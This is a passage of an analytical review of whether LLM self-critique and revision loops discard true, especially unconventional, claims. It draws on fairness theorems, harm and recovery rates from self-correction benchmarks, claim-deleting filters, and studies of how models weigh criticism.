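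Both sides had their facts right. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the first fact follows from the second whenever the groups reoffend at different rates, which in this data were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones. Her equation carries over to claims. Let p be the share of a group's claims that are true, and v the share of the kept claims that are true. Then

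share of false claims kept = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − true-claim loss)

If two groups differ in p, a reviser cannot lose the same share of true claims in both, keep the same share of false claims in both, and also leave the kept claims equally reliable in both. Among the 200 claims, at a threshold of 0.75, the reviser loses 20% of the true claims and keeps 20% of the false ones in each group. Because the groups differ in p, 97% of the kept conventional claims are true, compared with 80% of the kept unconventional ones. To make the kept unconventional claims equally reliable without losing more true ones, the critic would have to catch 98% of the false unconventional claims instead of 80%.

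*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result about the scores themselves, before anyone applies a threshold. Applied to claims, it shows that a critic whose probabilities are calibrated within each group can give true claims the same average score in both groups, and also give false claims the same average score in both groups, only if the critic is always certain and always right, or if the groups contain the same share of true claims.

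The proof is short. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the share of claims that are true, s. If true claims score T on average and false claims score F, the average is also s × T + (1 − s) × F. Setting the two equal gives

s × (1 − T) = (1 − s) × F

If both groups have the same T and F but different s, the equation can hold for both only when prediction is perfect, with T equal to 1 and F equal to 0.

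Among the 200 claims, the critic gives true conventional claims an average score of 0.92 and true unconventional ones 0.68. False conventional claims average 0.75, so this critic, though perfectly calibrated, scores them higher on average than true unconventional claims.

The theorem doesn't prove the hypothesis, because it doesn't determine which of the averages must differ. With these groups, a calibrated critic could give true claims of both kinds an average of 0.9, but only if it also gave false conventional claims an average of 0.9 and false unconventional claims an average of 0.1. It would be useless at telling true conventional claims from false ones, despite being excellent at this for unconventional claims. A self-critic is unlikely to be like this, since its training data presumably contains far more about conventional claims.

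### When the gap is bias

Bias, in the proper sense, means treating one claim more harshly than another that is equally likely to be true. The critic in the example never does this to unconventional claims. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend the equivalent standard for defendants, that people who pose similar risks should be treated similarly. They argue that unequal error rates are a poor sign of discrimination, because accurate scores will produce them whenever the groups' risks differ.

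A reviser could be biased by using a higher threshold for unconventional claims, such as keeping conventional claims if their estimated probability of being true is above 0.5 but unconventional ones only if it is above 0.75. It could also use one threshold for both but underestimate the unconventional claims. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.70 to the 50 unconventional claims that drew no objection, when 80% of them are true. At a threshold of 0.75 it would delete all of them, and the share of true unconventional claims it deletes would rise from 20% to 100%. The economist Gary Becker's definition of discrimination, which Corbett-Davies and Goel adopt, also covers this case because it includes people who act out of ignorance rather than prejudice.

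One likely cause of such underestimates is that the reviser counts the same doubt twice. In the example, an objection is new evidence because the critic objects four times as often to false claims as to true ones. But a real critic may object to a claim merely because it sounds unlikely. The reviser's estimate already accounts for that, so a claim with a 50% chance of being true should stay at 50%. If the reviser treats the objection as new evidence, it will lower the estimate to 20%.

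Calibration doesn't rule out bias either. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that judges loan applicants only by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated even though it denies loans to creditworthy people in risky neighbourhoods. Similarly, a critic could score claims only on how conventional they sound and ignore the arguments for them. It would give every conventional claim in the draft 0.9 and every unconventional claim 0.5, and both scores would be calibrated. At a threshold of 0.75, the reviser would keep all the true conventional claims and delete all 50 true unconventional ones. A critic that read the arguments could have saved 40 of those 50.

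Comparing outcomes is therefore not enough to tell whether a gap reflects bias. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) found that comparing success rates between groups could give misleading results in data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. The paper developed a test that estimates the threshold applied to each group, which is closer to what we would want to know about a reviser.

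A reviser can use a different threshold for unconventional claims without being biased, because the harm of omitting a truth may differ. Readers may have no other source for an unconventional truth, while they can find a conventional one in any textbook. Suppose a falsehood does 5 units of harm, omitting a conventional truth does 1, and omitting an unconventional truth does 3. The threshold for conventional claims is still 0.83, but for unconventional ones it falls to 5/8, or about 0.63. The reviser then keeps the 40 unconventional truths that drew no objection. It still removes the 10 that did, and would keep them only if an omission were more than four times as bad as a falsehood.

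Conversely, a false unconventional claim about a medicine could do more harm than a false conventional one if readers act on it and have no other source to warn them. A developer who knows the purpose of the text can judge which errors would do more harm, but a general instruction to find and fix faults doesn't include that judgement.

### Many critiques, and critics that must object

The discussion so far has assumed a single critique, but many loops run several rounds, and a true claim has to survive all of them. If a critic wrongly objects to 10% of true claims in each round, and the critiques are independent of one another, 0.9⁵, or 59%, of true claims escape objection through five rounds. A reviser that deletes whatever draws an objection would remove the other 41%. After fifteen rounds, the upper end of the range in Anthropic's web-design loop, only 21% would be left.

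The 10% is only an illustration, and measured rates at which second passes make correct answers wrong vary widely. Five critiques by one model are also unlikely to be independent. If they always raised the same objections, 90% of true claims would remain after five rounds, so the real figure should be between 59% and 90%.

Repeated critique can widen an existing gap between the losses of conventional and unconventional true claims, though repetition alone doesn't favour conventional ones. Suppose that in each round the critic wrongly objects to 10% of conventional true claims and 20% of unconventional ones, and the reviser removes every claim the critic objects to. After one round, the losses differ by 10 percentage points. After five independent rounds, the reviser has removed 41% of the conventional true claims and 67% of the unconventional ones, a difference of 26 points.

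Most of this loss comes from deleting a claim after a single objection. More critiques should help a reviser that weighs them all together. The critic of the 200 claims objects to 20% of truths and 80% of falsehoods. If five independent copies of it read the same draft, a true claim is 64 times as likely as a false one to draw exactly one objection. An unconventional claim that began with a 50% chance of being true would therefore have a more than 98% chance after drawing exactly one objection. This evidence is lost in a loop that deletes claims as it goes, because later critics never read the claims that earlier critiques removed.

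Some procedures also require the critic to find fault. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tested ways to make GPT-5 more reliable for engineers at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling equipment maker. In one procedure, the model drafts a project plan and then must name exactly three inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements. It must then correct all the flaws it named. The instructions give it no option to reject a criticism as mistaken.

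Freeman and colleagues asked for exactly three problems so that the model wouldn't return an empty critique. That worry is reasonable, since ChatGPT rarely found fault with its mathematics answers in the Self-Refine experiments. The revised plan beat the first draft in all ten trials, but the same model wrote and judged both, every trial used the same task, and nobody counted true claims before and after revision. The team acknowledges that the model may have named three matters of style rather than three real problems.

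If the forced objections target factual claims and the reviser deletes those claims, some of the losses of true claims are unavoidable. In a draft of ten claims with one false, objections to three different claims must hit at least two true ones. In a ten-claim draft with no errors, all three objections are mistaken and the reviser deletes 30% of the true claims.

A quota also changes which claims are at risk. A threshold keeps every claim that is likely enough to be true, while a quota makes the critic pick the three weakest claims, however likely they are to be true. Suppose a draft has seven conventional claims that are each 97% likely to be true and three unconventional ones that are each 80% likely. A threshold of 75% would keep all ten. A critic that must name three would choose the unconventional claims, and deleting them would remove an average of 2.4 true claims and 0.6 false ones.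 A quota is therefore an especially direct way to produce the hypothesized gap, though Freeman and colleagues' critic could avoid it by flagging vague wording or a missing requirement instead.

### Stating a probability instead

All of these losses arise because the reviser must either keep a claim or remove it. It could instead keep the claim and state how likely it is to be true. A well-known reply to Rudner is that scientists should likewise assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to accept or reject them. Rudner answered that this does not avoid the problem, because a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the claim that 0.8 is the right number. But a wrong probability does less damage than a deletion, because the reader still learns what the claim was.

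Cherian and colleagues built a system along these lines. It aims to keep at least 70% of an answer's claims and reports the guarantee it can then give, instead of deleting claims until it can give a 90% guarantee. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, guaranteeing a 90% chance that the answer was free of errors required deleting nearly all of it, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were free of errors.

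With a single confidence score for a whole answer, readers can't tell which claim to doubt. The system in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) prints a score beside each claim, which would suit unconventional claims better, but it first deletes the claims with low scores. Among the 200 claims, a reviser that printed 0.80 beside the unconventional claims that drew no objection would keep the 40 true ones that a threshold of 0.83 deletes. Printing 0.20 beside the other 50 unconventional claims would keep 10 more true ones, along with 40 false ones. Someone looking for research ideas might want those 50, but an encyclopedia reader probably would not.

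Stating probabilities works best when a mistake would harm some readers more than others, because each reader can then apply their own threshold. But the probabilities must also be accurate for unconventional claims, which good overall calibration does not ensure. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) examined models that recommend products and state their confidence. On Amazon data, 52% of Mistral's recommendations matched a real product when the user's target item was among the most popular, compared with 28% when it was among the least popular. Claude's share fell from 50% to 40%. The models' average confidence hardly changed. Obscure products are only loosely comparable to unconventional claims, and here the stated confidence was too high rather than too low. Still, a reader who relied on it would have been misled most often when the target item was obscure.

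Even when a text states probabilities, someone still has to choose a threshold if the reader can act on it in only one way. A nurse has to give one dose, and a program has to run one version of the code. The same applies in a long chain of model calls, where the next step may need a definite premise or another critic may treat "20% likely" as a fault to correct.

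## How often does a second pass lose something correct?

A second pass often makes a few percent of a model's correct answers wrong, but the figure ranges from zero to more than half, depending on the model, the task and the instruction to revise. Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) where each question has one checkable answer. Making a correct answer wrong is analogous to removing a true claim, so these results give some indication of how often revision might remove true claims. They provide much less evidence about whether it removes true claims more often when they are unconventional.

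### Harm and recovery

The harm rate is the share of initially correct answers that revision makes wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that it makes right. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, then revises its answers with a harm rate of 5% and a recovery rate of 40%.

| | Correct after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
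| Correct at first | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong at first | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls by half a point, from 90% to 89.5%, even though the model is eight times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. It simply had nine times as many correct answers to spoil. In general,

accuracy change = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

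If the model had started at 50%, the same two rates would have raised its accuracy by 17.5 points. Rearranging the equation shows that revision helps only when

recovery rate / harm rate > initial accuracy / (1 − initial accuracy)

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the right-hand side is 3 for a model that starts at 75% accuracy and 19 for one that starts at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above about 5.3% lowers accuracy even if the model fixes all its mistakes.

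*BiVerify* (2026) describes a real procedure with rates close to those in the table. It runs two kinds of check on mathematical answers, and it raised accuracy from 45.6% to 65.7% on 1,190 of them. The reported counts imply that it corrected 261 of about 647 wrong answers (40%) and spoiled about 22 of 543 correct ones (4%). At those rates, a model that was already 90% accurate would have gained less than half a percentage point.

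The final score doesn't show how many correct answers a procedure has spoiled. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), two kinds of feedback left a model with 126 and 125 correct answers out of 200. The first corrected five wrong answers and spoiled three correct ones, while the second corrected one and spoiled none. These numbers are too small to show which kind of feedback is safer.

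The same accounting extends to several rounds. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) reports that for one model, Llama3-8B, both rates stayed nearly constant from round to round. If they do, accuracy approaches

recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

wherever it started. With rates of 40% and 5% this limit is 89%, so a model that begins at 50% climbs towards it and one that begins at 95% sinks towards it. This may be part of the reason why Rahmani and colleagues found that accuracy mostly levelled off after the first round.

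### From GPT-4 to newer models

The best-known negative result dates from 2023, when Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its own answers to 200 grade-school math problems without outside help. The number of correct answers fell from 191 to 183. They reported only the totals, but Reitich used these to calculate how many correct answers GPT-4 spoiled. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so it could have fixed at most nine and must have spoiled between 8 and 17. That is a harm rate of 4% to 9%. When the researchers let GPT-4 revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, it fixed four and could not spoil any.

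The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which models had successfully corrected their own answers on general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback. Self-correction did work when reliable feedback came from outside the model.

Newer models do better, though not uniformly. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Repeated revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and did not change it for o4-mini. Only these three models had harm rates below 0.5%. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising cut its harm rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Preventing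 harm was therefore enough to stop the decline, but a larger improvement would have required a higher recovery rate.

A higher recovery rate may be hard to get from strong models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that after three rounds GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors and a Claude model 61%, while a stronger DeepSeek model had corrected only 20%. Most of GPT-3.5's errors (62%) were calculation slips, which a second pass can catch. Only 22% of DeepSeek's were, and the paper suggests that the rest came from how it had set up or reasoned through the problem. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but if there is one, better models have more correct answers to lose and fewer errors they can fix.

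### Twenty-nine open-weight models

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) provides the broadest comparison, covering 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and Corr2Cause (judging whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). For the second pass, each model received the question, its previous answer and an instruction to reconsider, but no new evidence. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 28 model settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

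Zhang gives the full transition counts for a few settings, and the rates below follow from them.

| Model | Benchmark | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
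| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 40.1% | 3.3% | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one also changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, more than three times the larger one's rate, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger one's fell 1.1. A developer who looked only at accuracy would keep the revision step for the smaller model without knowing that it lost 44 of the model's 230 correct answers.

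The smaller model's first score is suspiciously low. In another study, described below, a Llama-3.1-8B model got 46% on competition problems, which are harder than GSM8K's. Many of the smaller model's first answers in Zhang's test may have been cut short or written in a form the scoring program could not read. If so, some of the 381 recoveries fixed the format rather than the reasoning, and some of the 44 losses could be formatting failures too.

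The table also leaves out the worst case. On Corr2Cause, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 40.4% after revision. Revision must therefore have changed at least half of its correct answers to wrong ones, and more than that if it also corrected any mistakes.

Zhang also tested the effect of the instruction's wording by giving 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ with five different prompts. The neutral prompt asked for a quick check and told the model not to change its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Two prompts pressed the model to keep its answer, and two pressed it to switch if its reasoning had any plausible weakness. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more forcefully a prompt urged switching, the more the newly wrong answers outnumbered the corrected ones. Many critique-and-revise prompts assume the draft has faults, so they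 are probably closer to the switching prompts than to the neutral one.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in *Confidence v.s. Critique*. They measured separately how well models keep correct answers and how well they fix wrong ones. Using prompts or worked examples to improve one ability could make the other worse. Changing the format of the training data improved both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

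How often revision makes correct answers wrong depends on the whole procedure, not just the model. The other material a model sees during revision can matter as much as the instruction. Reitich showed Llama 3.2 another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems and had it solve them again. It had got 419 right on its own, and 114 of those became wrong, a harm rate of 27%. When the two models swapped roles, the harm rate was 6%. In a programming test, adding material written by another model raised the number of working programs that revision broke from 28 to 100, out of 357.

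The net change in correct answers can also be zero because revision leaves the answers unchanged. OLMo-3-7B, one of the models Zhang tested, had 533 correct answers on GSM8K both before and after revision. The procedure required a marker for keeping or changing each answer. The model marked 869 answers to keep, and the procedure kept another 432 by default.

### Can a model tell when to revise?

If revision breaks some correct answers and fixes some wrong ones in the same setting, it might help to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a small classifier, or gate, to select which first answers to revise, based on signals such as the model's confidence and whether the answer had a valid format. The fair test is whether the gate does better than both keeping every first answer and accepting every revision.

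On BoolQ, the gate sometimes prevented this loss. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% at first, 72.3% after revising every answer, and 86.0% with the gate. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.0% after full revision and 43.6% with the gate, so nearly all of the improvement over its first answers came from revision itself. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B stayed at 56.1% with the gate, while revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang also tested a selector that chose among the three policies for each setting, and in 10 of the 82 settings its choice did worse than leaving the answers alone.

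Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. Paired records survive for only two of the GSM8K settings, and for some gates nobody can now confirm that they were tuned and tested on different questions, so part of those gates' advantage may be an artefact. In one of the two settings with records, about half of the first reasoning traces were cut off by a length limit. The tests also left out commercial models. The 82 comparisons are good evidence that harm is common and varies widely, but weaker evidence for any single figure.

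A gate of this kind might help or hurt correct but unconventional answers. If it relies on the model's confidence, it will keep correct answers with high confidence and send those with low confidence for revision. Unconventional correct answers are more likely to have low confidence, so the gate could lower the overall harm rate while concentrating the remaining harm on them.

### Reflection and voting

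Many recent models reason at length before they answer, and often check a solution within the same response, without a separate request to find faults. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located every point where eight such models reached a possible answer to a mathematics problem. More than 90% of the reflections that followed left the answer unchanged, and for most models under 2% corrected a wrong answer.

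Averaged over five benchmarks, the models' final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than their first candidate answers, although 17% to 48% of their text came after the first candidate. Reflection lowered accuracy in a few cases, including one model that fell from 92.8% to 90.7% on a set of competition problems. For the most part, though, the models lost few correct answers because they changed few answers. They also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where reflection would seem more useful.

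Reflection did help in training. When Kang and colleagues trained two smaller models on examples with more reflection, accuracy rose by about 4 points. Almost all of the gain came from better first answers rather than better self-correction.

Another way to limit harm is to revise several attempts and take the most common final answer. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models make eight attempts at each problem and put each attempt through four rounds of critique and revision. On a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised attempts. Single corrections sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one, but most of these errors didn't change the final answer because the other attempts didn't share them.

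The critique itself contributed little to that result, since the model still reached 55.6% when it rewrote its attempts without one. Revision also takes far more computation than a single attempt, but the comparison matched the number of attempts, not the computation, so a plain vote among more attempts might have narrowed the gap.

Voting protects a correct answer that most attempts agree on, but works against one that only two of eight attempts reach. Asking the model to choose may not save that answer either. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that on 86 problems from a mathematics competition, GPT-5.4-mini had at least one correct answer among eight attempts on 54.7%, but picked a correct one on only 41.9%. It had the right answer to 47 problems and discarded it on 11. The experiment involved no revision, but the loss is similar because the model produced a correct answer and then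 passed it over.

### Longer answers

Revising a long text can remove some of its true claims and keep the rest, whereas a single final answer is either right or wrong. The closest benchmark evidence is from *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essay questions from the California bar exam and from Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and GPT-4.1 judged which ones an answer met. The tested models could revise their answers up to four times without feedback.

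The share of answers that met every criterion barely changed, and for some models it rose while the average share of criteria met fell.

| Model | Answers meeting all criteria, first → last | Criteria met on average, first → last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% → 29.1% | 53.4% → 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% → 31.3% | 72.5% → 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% → 16.2% | 60.7% → 56.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% → 21.8% | 67.9% → 64.2% |
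| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% → 7.9% | 44.8% → 34.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4's revisions made a few nearly perfect answers perfect, but they removed more of the content on the checklists than they added. A developer who counted only perfect answers would have seen a small improvement.

Most of DeepSeek-R1's decline came in the second revision. Transition percentages reported by Lee and colleagues imply that this revision lost 43% of what had been correct and recovered 14% of what had been wrong. The first revision had lost only about 6% of what had been correct.

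Some of this loss may occur because the revised answer doesn't repeat correct content, even though the critic didn't object to it. In one example in the paper, the model's later turn checks that the earlier solution is consistent and concludes that it needs no substantive changes, without reworking the problem. A revised answer that only confirms the earlier one will fail criteria that the earlier one met. A reader who receives only the last version still loses that content, but the remedy would be to keep the earlier text rather than make the critic less severe.

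The models mainly struggled to find faults in their answers. When Lee and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the checklist, without saying which criteria its answer had missed, the share of perfect answers rose to 75.8%. So these models can usually act on a sound objection, but they often fail to come up with one when they critique their own work.

### Steps that delete doubtful claims

Some methods check a long text claim by claim and delete whatever fails. Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes a draft, writes questions that would test the draft's facts, answers them, and rewrites the draft to agree with the answers. The model does best to answer without the draft in its input, since otherwise it may repeat the draft's mistake. If a draft biography says that a chemist was born in Leeds, the model might generate the question "Where was she born?"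 If it now answers "York", the rewrite will change the birthplace or leave it out.

When a second pass asks the model again about its claims without using an outside source, it checks the model's memory against itself. The model should give the same answer each time for a well-known fact, but it may recall an obscure one correctly in the draft and get it wrong when asked again. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a draft states a famous fact and an obscure fact correctly, and the model, when asked again, is right 98% of the time about the famous one and 60% of the time about the obscure one. If it deletes every claim that conflicts with its second answer, it will lose the famous fact 2% of the time and the obscure one 40% of the time.

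A claim can be obscure without being unconventional, such as the unsurprising claim that a little-known chemist was born in Leeds. But a model has probably seen both obscure and unconventional truths less often than common knowledge, so a check that relies on recall could wrongly reject either kind.

The conformal filters of the previous section delete claims that score below a cutoff, which the developer sets using a sample of checked answers. For each answer in the sample, the developer finds the lowest cutoff that would have removed every false claim, just above the score of the highest-scoring false one. If the sample has 99 answers and the target is for 90% of filtered answers to contain no false claims, the developer uses the 90th lowest of the 99 cutoffs. The target then holds for new answers as long as they resemble the sample.

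This explains why the filters remove so many true claims. Suppose an answer contains true claims with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and a false claim that scores 0.75. Removing the false claim takes a cutoff above 0.75, which also removes the true claim at 0.60. The same cutoff then applies to every future answer, including those with no false claims. A few high-scoring false claims in the sample can therefore cause many later answers to lose true claims with lower scores.

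Rehman and Yeh's figures for GPT-6 Luna imply that, with a 95% target, the filter deleted at least 43% of the supported claims in the best collection of questions and 85% in the worst, even if every claim it kept was supported. These losses are far higher than most of the harm rates for revised answers, partly because a filter can only delete claims, not repair them.

If the model is less confident about rare facts, the filter will delete a larger share of true rare claims than of true common ones. But in the study of product recommendations described earlier, the models were about as confident about obscure products as about popular ones. If the same holds for factual claims, a filter would delete true rare claims no more often than true common ones, but would let more false rare claims through. Rehman and Yeh's totals don't show which happens, because they don't separate rare claims from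 common ones.

### The missing label

An average harm rate doesn't show whether a second pass spoils some kinds of correct claim more often than others. If 90 of a model's 100 correct answers are conventional and 10 are unconventional, a harm rate of 5% could mean that the second pass spoils 5% of each kind, or that it spoils 4% of the conventional answers and 14% of the unconventional ones.

The rate at which revision spoils correct answers does differ between groups of problems. Reitich grouped arithmetic problems by how many operations were nested inside one another. An average rate over all the problems could give poor predictions for a test with a different mix, and separate rates for each group did better on average. On GSM8K, features of the problem's wording explained little about which answers revision would spoil. But neither nesting nor wording has much to do with whether an answer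 is unconventional, and it is hard to say what feature of an arithmetic problem would, because the answers don't conflict with anyone's view of the world.

Corr2Cause comes closer, since a causal claim can sound plausible without following from the given correlations. A correct "no" may then go against common sense, and Zhang instructed models on this benchmark not to rely on world knowledge. The published results don't separate those cases from those where logic and common sense agree.

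In mathematics, the closest equivalent to an unconventional truth may be a correct answer that a model reaches in only a few of its attempts. Experiments that sample eight attempts per problem already contain such answers, so researchers could check whether revision replaces them with wrong answers more often than it does correct answers that most attempts share. This would measure the effect on answers that are unlikely for the model, which may differ from those that informed people find unlikely.

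## Do models give criticism more weight than it deserves?

When a model gives up a correct answer after an objection, the objection may have been a good one, or the model may have overrated it. We can only tell which if we know how much weight the objection deserved. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) told models how accurate an adviser was, which gave a measure of how much weight the advice deserved. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, gave opposing advice far too much weight, but it also tended to stick to its own answer when that answer was visible.

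### Advice of a stated accuracy

Each of the main questions gave two options for a city's latitude, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma chose correctly about three quarters of the time. It then received a second prompt containing another language model's answer and that model's accuracy, and made a final choice.

The adviser was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, and could set its accuracy from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points. They also either left Gemma's first answer in the conversation or replaced it with "xx". Gemma faced 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations of these settings. The researchers measured its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, after rescaling them to match its accuracy on other questions.

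Suppose the model is 80% confident in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks a. If b is right, the adviser has made a mistake, which happens 30% of the time. If a is right, the adviser has answered correctly, which happens 70% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the new confidence in b:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

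An ideal reasoner would lose 17 points of confidence and keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, its confidence should have risen by only 10 points, to 90%. Opposing advice should therefore move a confident reasoner further than supporting advice, so a larger reaction to criticism is not an error in itself. For this reason, Kumaran and colleagues compared the reaction to each kind of advice with the ideal reaction to that kind.

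When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after opposing advice, and 1.10 times as far after supporting advice. In the example, the larger error would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch answers.

Gemma's pattern of switching answers shows the same error. Under Bayes' rule, a model should change its answer only if its confidence in that answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

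| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

On a two-option question, an adviser who is right half the time does no better than chance, so its advice should not change a model's answer. Given such advice, Gemma still switched its answer more often than not when its confidence was below 77%.

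If a reviser treated claims in a draft this way, it could remove more true unconventional claims than true conventional ones, even with no bias against unconventional claims. If it were 70% confident in a true unconventional claim and 90% confident in a true conventional one, a worthless objection to each would usually make it give up the first and keep the second. Objections from an adviser with 70% accuracy would narrow the gap, because the reviser would usually give up both claims. This is an inference from questions about latitude, where no answer is unconventional.

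The advice also differed from a real critique in that it contained only a vote and an accuracy figure, whereas a critic gives reasons that the reviser has to judge. Gemma could only keep its answer or switch to the other one, so the experiment didn't measure how often a model would soften a claim instead.

### Attachment to a visible answer

Showing Gemma its own answer cut how often it changed that answer from 32.5% to 13.1%, averaged over all kinds of advice. All the changes it made with its answer visible came after opposing advice. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma had no new information, but seeing its own choice still left it about 21 points more confident than it should have been.

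Tests by Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Gemma favored its own answer rather than any answer it could see. The effect vanished when they attributed the first answer to another model in the prompt. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma was not simply copying the visible answer either, because when they replaced its answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time. The effect also didn't depend on recalling facts from training, since it persisted with invented cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt.

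Larger Gemma and OpenAI models showed similar effects. The table shows how they behaved after opposing advice. The last two columns compare final confidence in the first answer with the ideal, so a negative number means the model lost too much confidence.

| Model | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer visible | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | −30 points | +9 points |
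| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | −34 | +1 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | −31 | −25 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available | not available |

In the two Gemma models, attachment to the first answer and oversensitivity to criticism roughly cancelled out on average when the answer was visible, but errors on individual questions could still be large in either direction. In GPT-4o, oversensitivity far outweighed attachment, and the model switched almost as often when its answer was visible as when it was hidden.

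When answers were hidden, opposing advice moved the larger Gemma 3.40 times as far as it should have and GPT-4o 2.44 times. Supporting advice again had nearly the right effect. OpenAI did not expose o1-preview's token probabilities, so the researchers could measure its attachment but not whether it overweighted criticism. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice, so it could not be analyzed further. The 2026 journal version by Kumaran and colleagues, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, keeps both findings.

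### Leniency towards one's own work

Much of the evidence suggests that models are lenient with their own errors, which is not what one might expect if they overreact to criticism. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a model's own unfinished answer or in a user's message, then let the model continue. The simplest error was "The answer is 3" in reply to 1 + 1. On grade-school mathematics, 14 open-weight models reached the right answer 18% of the time on average when the error was in their own text and 88% when it was in the user's.

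Tsui calls this shortfall the self-correction blind spot. It averaged 64.5% across models and tasks, meaning that models corrected about 64.5% fewer errors in their own text than in a user's, not that they missed 64.5% of their own errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error raised the 18% to 80%, so the models were mostly able to correct themselves but did not. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which rarely show a writer catching a mistake halfway through.

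A critique step asks the model to check its work, which Tsui's tests did not, and this request may have much the same effect as "Wait". But in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found that models could still be less likely to correct a claim in their own reasoning than the same claim labelled as coming from elsewhere, even when every prompt told them to audit their work. Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected a wrong arithmetic claim in its own reasoning, but it rejected the same claim 60% of the time when it appeared as a user's message and 87% of the time when it appeared as a stored memory. Relabelling claims this way significantly increased explicit corrections in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task.

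Each test had only 30 problems, and relabelling did not make final answers more accurate, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. In a critique step, though, the critic's main job is to name faults. The main comparison used only wrong claims, so it doesn't show whether a critic that treats a draft as someone else's would also object to more of its true claims.

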